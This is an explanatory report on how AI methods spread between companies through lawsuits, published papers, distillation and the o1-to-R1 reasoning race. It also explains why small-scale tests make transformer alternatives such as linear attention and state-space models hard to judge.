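Employees who are free to join a rival still may not take confidential files or disclose trade secrets. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had misappropriated confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the case in February 2026. The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI claimed OpenAI wanted to learn about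 advanced training techniques.

Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She noted that asking candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring (Konduparty, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a campaign of harassment by Elon Musk, who controls xAI. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

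The court dismissed the case before deciding whether any method reached OpenAI. Had the case continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what Li knew. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, expects proving use to be one of the hardest parts of such cases. Lawsuits are therefore a poor measure of how much know-how moves between companies.

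### What companies publish and what they keep

Developers of open models publish many details of their methods, which any competitor can read. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an online forum, lists several of these, including the settings that kept a training run of 15.5 trillion tokens stable, ways to rephrase training text, and a schedule for adjusting the size of each weight update. It estimates that a single published optimiser, Muon, improves compute efficiency by about a factor of two. This estimate is rough and unreviewed, and the true gain may depend on the size of the model.

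OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, but other companies have switched between open and closed releases. Several Chinese developers released weights after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. One of them, Baidu, had been committed to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason for changing, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta later launched Muse Spark as an online service and reportedly planned to offer open versions of its new models only "eventually".

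Rivals can sometimes rebuild a method from hints. After Google DeepMind revealed the results of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team tried to reproduce the system. The team knew the broad design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or training procedure. Within seven months they had a system that scored about 80% on a standard measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the team's system may have needed about half as much training compute.

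### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models spread through several of these channels. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to make useful steps more likely.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek and Alibaba preview reasoning models of their own |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1, and Google an experimental reasoning version of Gemini |
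| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a technical report |
| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 and Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both able to reason at length |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 |

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the procedure, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Rivals learned that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but they had to work out the procedure themselves.

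DeepSeek already had part of a recipe. In early 2024, before o1 appeared, it had published a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The usual method trains a second network, a critic, to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO does without the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

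If two of four answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on worked examples and then used GRPO on reasoning problems, with fixed rules to check the answers. Next it trained the model again, using good answers from the result as worked examples, and finished with reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks.

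DeepSeek probably took the direction, or at least confidence in it, from OpenAI and worked out much of the procedure on its own. The timing supports this, since DeepSeek had a preview ready about ten weeks after OpenAI's. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of the pieces. The o1 announcement would then have persuaded rivals to attempt the approach by showing that it was possible, an effect Epoch AI compares to that of the first four-minute mile.

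DeepSeek took longer to match o1 than to imitate it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2, just below o1's 142.8, but by then OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

Within six months, at least five rivals had followed OpenAI into the same kind of research. This was only partly herding, because o1's results were public evidence and each company could test the approach itself. But the shift greatly reduced the number of separate research directions. Several companies were still looking for their own procedures, and DeepSeek then published a method that others could adopt.

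### Training on a rival's answers

A company can also copy what a rival's model does without learning how the rival built it. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies call this distillation too, although the copier usually sees only the answers and not the probabilities behind them.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. The researcher Nathan Lambert suggested a figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would come to about 100 billion tokens, and he thought that amount could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Google has also complained, and Fast Company Middle East reported that one actor allegedly sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts. These accusations come from companies that stand to lose from the practice.

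OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. When the journal *Nature* later reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its web pretraining data would have included some text written by AI.

Word patterns are another kind of evidence, because a model tends to pick up the phrases used most often by the model it learned from. According to one such analysis, which Epoch AI treats cautiously, DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Some have suggested that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, so rivals may also be borrowing from DeepSeek.

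Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, needs little data. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 4 billion tokens generated by R1, roughly one four-thousandth of the text that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. The smaller the model being trained, the less it benefits.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
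|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a company needs for a broad range of skills severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten. Distillation cannot take a company past the model it copies. Lambert also argues that reasoning across many kinds of task takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a company that uses distillation still has to build the same training systems as its rivals. Distillation therefore directly makes products more alike and also draws the companies that use it further into the same paradigm.

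### How long a lead lasts

If methods and capabilities spread this easily, leads should be short. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. Because the scores are estimates, the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and they counted an open model as level with the leading one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

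Epoch AI's test of whether an open model has caught up is lenient because it allows for the chance that the model is as good as one that scored higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, scored 153.5. The test allows for the chance that K2.6 was as good as Gemini 3 Pro. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap on a given day was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

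Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so leads have not become shorter on this index. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

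The lag also depends on the skill. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model it tested in 2026 trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months. Scores may also make the followers look closer than they are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

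These figures don't distinguish copying from independent work. If a new training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes in an example, a company four months behind has only about a month to work out what its rival did, which is hardly enough time to start from nothing. A short lag may therefore mean that the companies were already working on much the same things.

### When rivals' assistants suggest the same ideas

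Developers now use AI models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If the models at different companies tend to suggest the same ideas, the companies' projects could become more alike even if no one changes jobs or reads a rival's paper.

Suppose there are 50 untested ideas, and each of six developers can afford to test five.

| How the developers choose (illustration) | Different ideas tested, on average |
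|---|---|
| Each picks five at random | 23 |
| All take three from the same AI ranking and pick two at random | 14 |
| All take five from the same AI ranking | 5 |

The loss is smaller if the ranking is good, since five well-chosen ideas may be worth more than 23 random ones. It is larger if the assistants tend to overlook the same good ideas. They learned from the published record, which has thousands of papers on transformers and few on most alternatives, so they could well rate an unfamiliar architecture as unpromising for the same reasons that people do.

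The evidence that AI models lead rival developers toward similar research is indirect. Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes on exam questions, but they may still suggest different experiments. The largest developers also mostly use their own models, which have access to private results that could make their suggestions differ. And an assistant that makes experiments cheaper could lead a company to test ideas it would otherwise have skipped. A direct test would give several companies' models the same research problem and compare their proposals, then check whether teams that use the models choose more similar projects than teams that do not.

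### Catching up and thinking alike

Spillovers help companies catch up, but they also make the next round of projects more alike. For example, five developers might each find a different improvement in a year, with each improvement cutting the compute a model needs by 20%. If they keep their findings secret, each ends the year needing 20% less compute. If all the findings spread, each needs about 67% less. But all five then start from the same recipe and see the same next steps, so they might pursue only two different projects the following year. Each would still gain more from two shared findings than from one secret finding of its own.

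Spillovers can have a different effect on rare discoveries, such as a replacement for the transformer. If each separate project has a 10% chance of finding a new method, five projects give the field a 41% chance, and two give it 19%. Spillovers can therefore speed up the ordinary progress that benchmarks measure while making a change of paradigm less likely, if they lead developers to pursue similar projects. The size of the second effect is a guess, because researchers have measured staff mobility and the time methods take to spread much better than whether companies' projects become more similar afterwards.

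Spillovers also reduce the reward for innovating first. Gilson warned that a region has to weigh the benefit of letting knowledge flow freely against a smaller incentive to make the original innovation. The same problem discourages firms from doing groundwork that their rivals can exploit.

Secrecy lets a company keep the benefit of an unusual method for longer, which gives it more reason to look for one. It also hides failures, so several companies may spend money on the same failed method without knowing that others have tried it. But a company can hide its training methods more easily than it can hide which line of research worked. OpenAI concealed how it had trained o1, and its rivals still learned from the launch what to work on. To hide that too, a company would have to keep a successful model off the market, and rivals would then have to rely mainly on gossip and former employees.

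## Why is it hard to test an alternative without frontier-scale computing?

Developers can quickly test an unfamiliar method in a small model, but the method that performs best in a small model does not always perform best in a large one. Frontier systems already cost hundreds of millions of dollars each in 2024, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), so developers judge most ideas from small experiments instead of trying every one at full size.

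### A gain that changes with scale

Compute-equivalent gain is how many times less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If the old method reaches a given error with 300 units of compute and the new one reaches it with 100, the gain is 3. Researchers often report the gain as a single number, but it can depend on how much compute the old method used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function, f. When the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with

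C / f(C)

If an alternative's gain is the same at every scale, one test at any size is enough to measure it. If the gain grows with compute, a small test understates the gain at frontier scale. The gain can also shrink as compute grows. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, cites a claim that filtering the training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

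### From the LSTM to the transformer

Before the transformer, a leading design for language models was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads tokens one at a time and carries forward a running memory of what came before. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved every eight to nine months from 2012, a gain of about 22,000-fold by 2023. It was unclear which inventions had produced this gain, and Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the transformer while trying to explain it.

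They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time. Starting from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component, compared with the older one | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW) instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
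| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of weight updates | Under 1.05 |

These gains overlap. Four of the changes would give a gain of 3.55 if their separate effects multiplied, but a transformer with all four had a gain of only 1.33 over one with none.

The researchers then trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate (the size of each weight update) separately for each design. They subtracted 1.9 from every model's error, their estimate of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew as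 the models got larger.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Remaining error of 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Remaining error of 2.5 | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | About 77 |

The two exponents imply that the gain grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093). A transformer without the four later improvements had almost the same slope as the modern one, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from those improvements as independent of scale.

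They identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised growing the model much faster than the data, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Extrapolated to a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer is 352-fold. The Chinchilla correction adds a factor of 3.7 and the other changes they counted add a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

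The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer in the study had about 1/55,000 as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves over roughly five more orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation the researchers tried. Forethought suspects that the 88% is too low. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture of experts a constant gain of 2, but other studies found that the gain grows with compute, reaching 7 at 10²² operations in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ in another.

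The transformer was already well ahead in the smallest of these models, so a small-scale test would have favoured it. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that a method might do worse than its rival at small sizes and better at large ones. They give no example, and a field that relied on small-scale tests would have trouble finding one.

### An alternative that starts out ten times worse

Suppose an alternative to the transformer is ten times less efficient than the incumbent at 10¹⁹ operations, and that its relative efficiency grows with compute to the power 0.25, slightly more slowly than the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Its gain is then

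f(C) = 0.1 × (C / 10¹⁹)^0.25

The costs in the table are for runs on Nvidia's H100 chip, which Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, rates at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table assumes that a run achieves 25% of that speed and that an hour on the chip costs $2.25. Both figures are midpoints of the ranges that Denain and Wu used for recent training runs.

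| Incumbent's compute (illustration) | Alternative's gain | Compute the alternative needs to match it | Cost of the incumbent's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1 | 10²⁰ | $25 |
| 10²¹ | 0.32 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | $2,500 |
| 10²³ | 1 | 10²³ | $250,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | $25 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10 | 10²⁶ | $2.5 billion |

A researcher who tests both methods once, at 10¹⁹ operations, would abandon the alternative. Another who also tests them at 10²¹ would see the gap shrink from a factor of ten to about three, after spending only a few thousand dollars on each method. But she would have to trust that the trend will continue, because the methods break even at 10²³, a hundred times beyond her largest test, and the alternative's tenfold advantage appears at 10²⁷, a million times beyond it. A run of 10²⁷ operations would probably be larger than any yet attempted, since Forethought cites a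 figure of about 10²⁶ for today's training runs.

Small errors in the slope matter a great deal. If the true power were 0.15, the two methods would perform equally well at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, where each run costs more than $100 million. At 10²⁷, the alternative would be only 1.6 times better. The researcher would have to tell the two cases apart using small models with imperfect settings.

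### Settings that favour the incumbent

Every training run depends on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen beforehand, such as the learning rate. Researchers have spent years finding good ones for transformers. A new design often starts with those settings, which may suit it badly.

Error falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in efficiency. On the transformer's curve, a 10% higher remaining error is equivalent to using 2.8 times less compute (1.1 to the power 1/0.093). If poor settings raise an alternative's remaining error by 10%, it would therefore look almost three times less efficient than it is.

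The same problem affects studies that try to be fair. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings could narrow the transformer's lead. They cite plain gradient descent as an example. Researchers long thought it inferior for transformers, until one study found that with the right settings it nearly caught up.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and tested them at about 223 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped tended to be minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code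 was correct. The team kept the settings fixed for almost every design, but gave two designs a different optimiser because they did much worse than the baseline with the shared one.

These results could mean that most of the proposed improvements were never real, or that an improvement depends on many details of its original setting. In the second case, a design would lose some of its advantage outside the environment it was built for, and the loss would likely be larger for a design that differs greatly from the transformer.

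### Chips and software that suit the winner

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but general-purpose processors were slow at multiplying large matrices because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel to memory. Deep networks became practical only after researchers began using graphics chips, originally developed for video games and film. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

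Software can have the same effect. Until the 1990s, most AI researchers programmed in LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker argues that this helped symbolic AI stay popular for so long.

Specialised AI chips may have made it more expensive to try something different. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. A chip made for such a design would have been a poor investment, because a new chip then took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and a manufacturer needs lasting demand. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI, warning that chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token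 by token.

Compute-equivalent gain does not include this penalty, because it counts operations rather than time or money. An alternative that needs half as many operations as a transformer, but runs at 5% of the chip's peak speed compared with the transformer's 25%, would cost two and a half times as much to train.

The hardware lottery doesn't fully explain the transformer's success, though. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, so chip speed did not affect their comparison, and the transformer still beat the LSTM by a growing margin. Chips also suit transformers partly because transformers were useful enough to justify designing chips for them. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

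### Rankings that change with size

The curves can cross in practice. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture changed with size. The table gives three architectures' scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search, and Performer used an early form of linear attention.

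| Size (parameters of the plain transformer) | Plain transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 56.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Small (60 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| Base (223 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Large (738 million) | 78.3 | 77.1 | 52.4 |

Of the ten designs, the plain transformer improved fastest with size, although it was not always the best at a given size. Small tests in this study therefore made the alternatives look more competitive than they were in larger models. That makes it reasonable to be sceptical of claims that a design which is behind in small models will catch up in larger ones, but this 2022 result covers particular designs and may not hold for newer ones. Linear attention has improved since Performer, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a form of it in most of its layers.

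*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated Narang and colleagues' exercise with newer designs. It compared a standard transformer with 19 modified versions, each with about 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers trained every version with the same data and settings and judged it by its average score on 12 tests. They also trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores varied by chance.

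Six modifications scored higher than chance would suggest, but only two passed a stricter threshold that accounted for the number of comparisons. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The versions that had improved at the smaller size and were stable at the larger one ranked differently at the two sizes, with a slight tendency for the order to reverse.

In some cases, prediction error was also a poor guide to test scores. One replacement for the usual attention formula had an error only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its average test score was 16 percentage points lower.

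Two of the designs that performed poorly are similar to ones that leading companies have since adopted. One passes several parallel streams between layers, as DeepSeek's recent models do, and the other lets a layer retrieve information from earlier layers, as Kimi K3 does. The first scored 2 points below the standard model at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion. The second scored 6 points below the standard model. These results do not conflict with the companies' results, because Zhao and colleagues did not tune each method, whereas DeepSeek modified the streams to keep training stable, and the companies' versions also differ in their details. But a developer that relied on a small test with the same settings for every method would have rejected both ideas.

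### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers can deal with these problems by training a design at several sizes, fitting its own scaling law and extending the curve. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice in industry and presents a public platform that makes it available to academics, whose comparisons are often small and limited to a single size. In the first phase, a contributor trains a new design and a standard one at five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and compares the two curves. The second phase is a training run for a billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. For the platform's two standard designs, the fitted curves differed from the measured errors by less than 0.3% on average within the tested range.

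The cost of this procedure depends on how unfamiliar the design is. If it is close to a standard one, the contributor can reuse the standard settings and train one model at each budget, which costs about $360 at the prices used above. For a very different design, the platform suggests trying four to six model sizes at each budget and searching for good settings at each size, for example by testing 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of data the model processes before each weight update). This takes 64 to 96 times as many runs and costs roughly $23,000 to $35,000. The invented alternative from earlier would be about 18 times less efficient than the incumbent at the lowest budget and 5.6 times less efficient at the highest, so a careful test would show it catching up but still far behind.

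Another technique, maximal update parametrisation, reduces the computing needed for tuning. It is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rate as the network gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows that developers who follow the rules can find nearly the best settings for a large model by tuning a small one. But the rules depend on the architecture. *FM4NPP* (2025), which describes a model for nuclear and particle physics, gives corrected rules for Mamba, a state space model, based on a separate analysis of that design. Someone who invents a new architecture may have to do a similar analysis before a small test can predict how it will perform at a larger scale.

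Companies also increase the size of their tests in stages. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that activates 23.4 billion parameters per token. Before the main run, the company tested changes to its recipe on models with about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. The last step was therefore only about a fourfold increase, and other developers had already trained models with this kind of design at much larger sizes.

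Even transformer researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from small models. Later work traced the mistake in Kaplan and colleagues' advice partly to the small size of their models. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the advice at 10²⁰ operations took only about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary, a difference that is easy to miss. At 2023 budgets, it took 3.7 times as much. Researchers understood transformers better than any other design, and many groups had reason to check the advice. A similar error in the scaling curve of an obscure alternative could easily go uncorrected.

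Scaling laws work well for changes within the transformer family because developers can check their predictions against previous large runs. For an unfamiliar design, developers can use scaling laws to judge whether it is catching up with transformers and whether a larger test is worthwhile, but they still need to run that test. Scaling laws are even less useful for systems trained to do something other than predict the next token, because their errors can't be compared with those of a next-token predictor, so developers need another shared measure of performance.

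### Who can pay for a fair test?

Barnett's figures suggest that inventing a method takes much less compute than confirming it at scale. He catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each method's original paper. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight graphics chips, which would cost about $100 at the prices above. Roughly half the methods could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s.

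These totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later testing at larger sizes. The catalogue also contains only methods that made it into a leading model. A method that did badly in small models would probably never have got that far, so Barnett's evidence cannot show how many such methods there are.

A small group can still test a good deal. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models at several sizes. Every experiment can run on eight H100s, and the longest takes less than two days. But the compute used to develop new methods in Barnett's catalogue grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. On that trend, a typical method in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations to develop, which would cost about $2.5 million at these prices.

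A frontier developer can afford far more. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $25 million, or 0.5% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Screening 50 unpromising designs with fully tuned tests, at about $30,000 each, would take $1.5 million of computing. Any design whose gap was closing could then move on to a run at 10²³ operations for another $250,000. Staff would probably cost more than the computing, since they would have to write efficient software for each design and work out why it fails. A university group could seldom pay for such a programme, and a well-funded start-up could pay for the screening but not for many full-size runs afterwards.

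Pretraining is also only the first stage of training. Reflection trained Beam by reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or about seven million chip-hours. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works poorly below a certain scale, because a model that almost never succeeds at a task has few successes to learn from, but it knows of no reliable formula relating compute to the gains from reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore see a new architecture pass every small pretraining test and still be unsure whether it would learn well from reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability.

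## Have other sequence models come close to replacing transformers?

No sequence model without attention is known to have led at frontier scale. Developers have instead combined the most useful part of these models, a memory that stays the same size however long the text is, with a small number of attention layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has this design. Processing long texts this way takes much less computation. The evidence that the design also makes models more capable is weaker, and much of it comes from companies testing their own designs.

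### Why long texts are expensive

Attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so a text of L tokens takes about L²/2 comparisons in each attention calculation. A text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The memory needed to store keys and values also grows with every token.

Linear attention avoids both costs by changing the formula, as Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, set out. Leaving out a scaling constant, ordinary attention gives token t the output

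xₜ = Σ exp(qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(qₜ·kᵢ)

Here qₜ is the query, a list of numbers that represents what token t is looking for. The key and value of token i are kᵢ and vᵢ, and the sums run over all tokens up to t. The exponential ties each query to each key, so the model has to go back to every key whenever a new query arrives. Linear attention replaces exp(q·k) with a product of two separate terms, φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function. The query then moves outside the sums, and the model needs only two running totals:

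Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)vₜ and zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

The output is φ(qₜ)Sₜ divided by φ(qₜ)zₜ. The totals Sₜ and zₜ stay the same size as the sequence gets longer, and updating them takes the same amount of work for every token.

Kimi K3 has 69 layers with linear attention and 24 with latent attention, which keeps a compressed entry for every token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post about software for running the model, reports how much memory each kind of layer needs when eight chips share the work.

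| Length of text | Comparisons in one ordinary attention calculation | Memory for K3's 69 linear layers | Memory for K3's 24 latent-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 500,000 | 54 MB | 27 MB |
| 100,000 tokens | 5 billion | 54 MB | 2.7 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 500 billion | 54 MB | 27 GB |

If all 93 layers kept an entry for every token, a million tokens would need about 105 GB. By these figures, a linear layer needs less memory than a latent-attention layer only for texts longer than about 700 tokens. The gain in speed starts at about 8,000 tokens, according to earlier work that *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites.

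### What a fixed-size memory gives up

The running totals mix everything the model has read. Suppose a text gives a kettle's temperature as 20 degrees and later as 90, and the model stores both under the same key. Plain linear attention returns the average, 55. Newer designs use the delta rule. Before storing 90, the model looks up the key, finds 20, and adds only the difference of 70, so it later returns 90.

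Two further changes help the model discard what it no longer needs. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3-Next, makes old information fade at a rate the network sets as it reads. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, sets a separate rate for each row of the memory, so one kind of information can fade while another stays. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, compares the two in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Moonshot's version scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics, and the developers adopted it.

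These changes make better use of the memory without removing its limit. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a model will copy a random text wrongly more than half the time if its memory has too few bits to store the text. A memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers can store only about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By contrast, they constructed a small transformer that could copy very long strings.

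A large enough memory could hold a short text in full, so they also tested whether models learn to copy in practice. They trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 300 characters. The transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task. When they trained the models on strings of up to 50 characters and tested them on longer ones, the transformers' accuracy fell gradually, while Mamba's dropped to zero almost at once.

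The last test used models that other groups had already trained on ordinary text. Each model had to look up a number in a phone book included in its input. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size. Mamba was better at predicting the next token, so a developer who compared only prediction error would have missed this weakness.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured the same limit in much smaller models, which had to remember up to 128 facts with 256 possible values each. With 128 facts to remember, a recurrent model with a memory of 64 numbers got 99.4% of the answers wrong, about as bad as guessing. Adding one attention layer while keeping the same recurrent memory cut the error to zero. The comparison was unequal because the attention layer added storage, but it shows that a model may need only a little attention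 to recover exact recall.

### State-space models

A state-space model updates its memory with a short formula for each token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the token's input, hₜ is the memory and yₜ is the output. A sets how much of the old memory is kept, B how much of the new token is added, and C what the model reads out. In S4, an early version, A, B and C are the same for every token. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, calculates them from the input, so the network can store important tokens and ignore filler.

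Models of this kind without any attention have stayed small. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) describes its model as "the first competitive attention-free 7b language model". That model has 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many.

Chen and colleagues cite what is probably the fairest test, which compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. The pure state-space model did worse at recall and copying, as expected from Jelassi and colleagues' results. A model that mixed Mamba-2 and attention layers did at least as well as models that used only one of the two.

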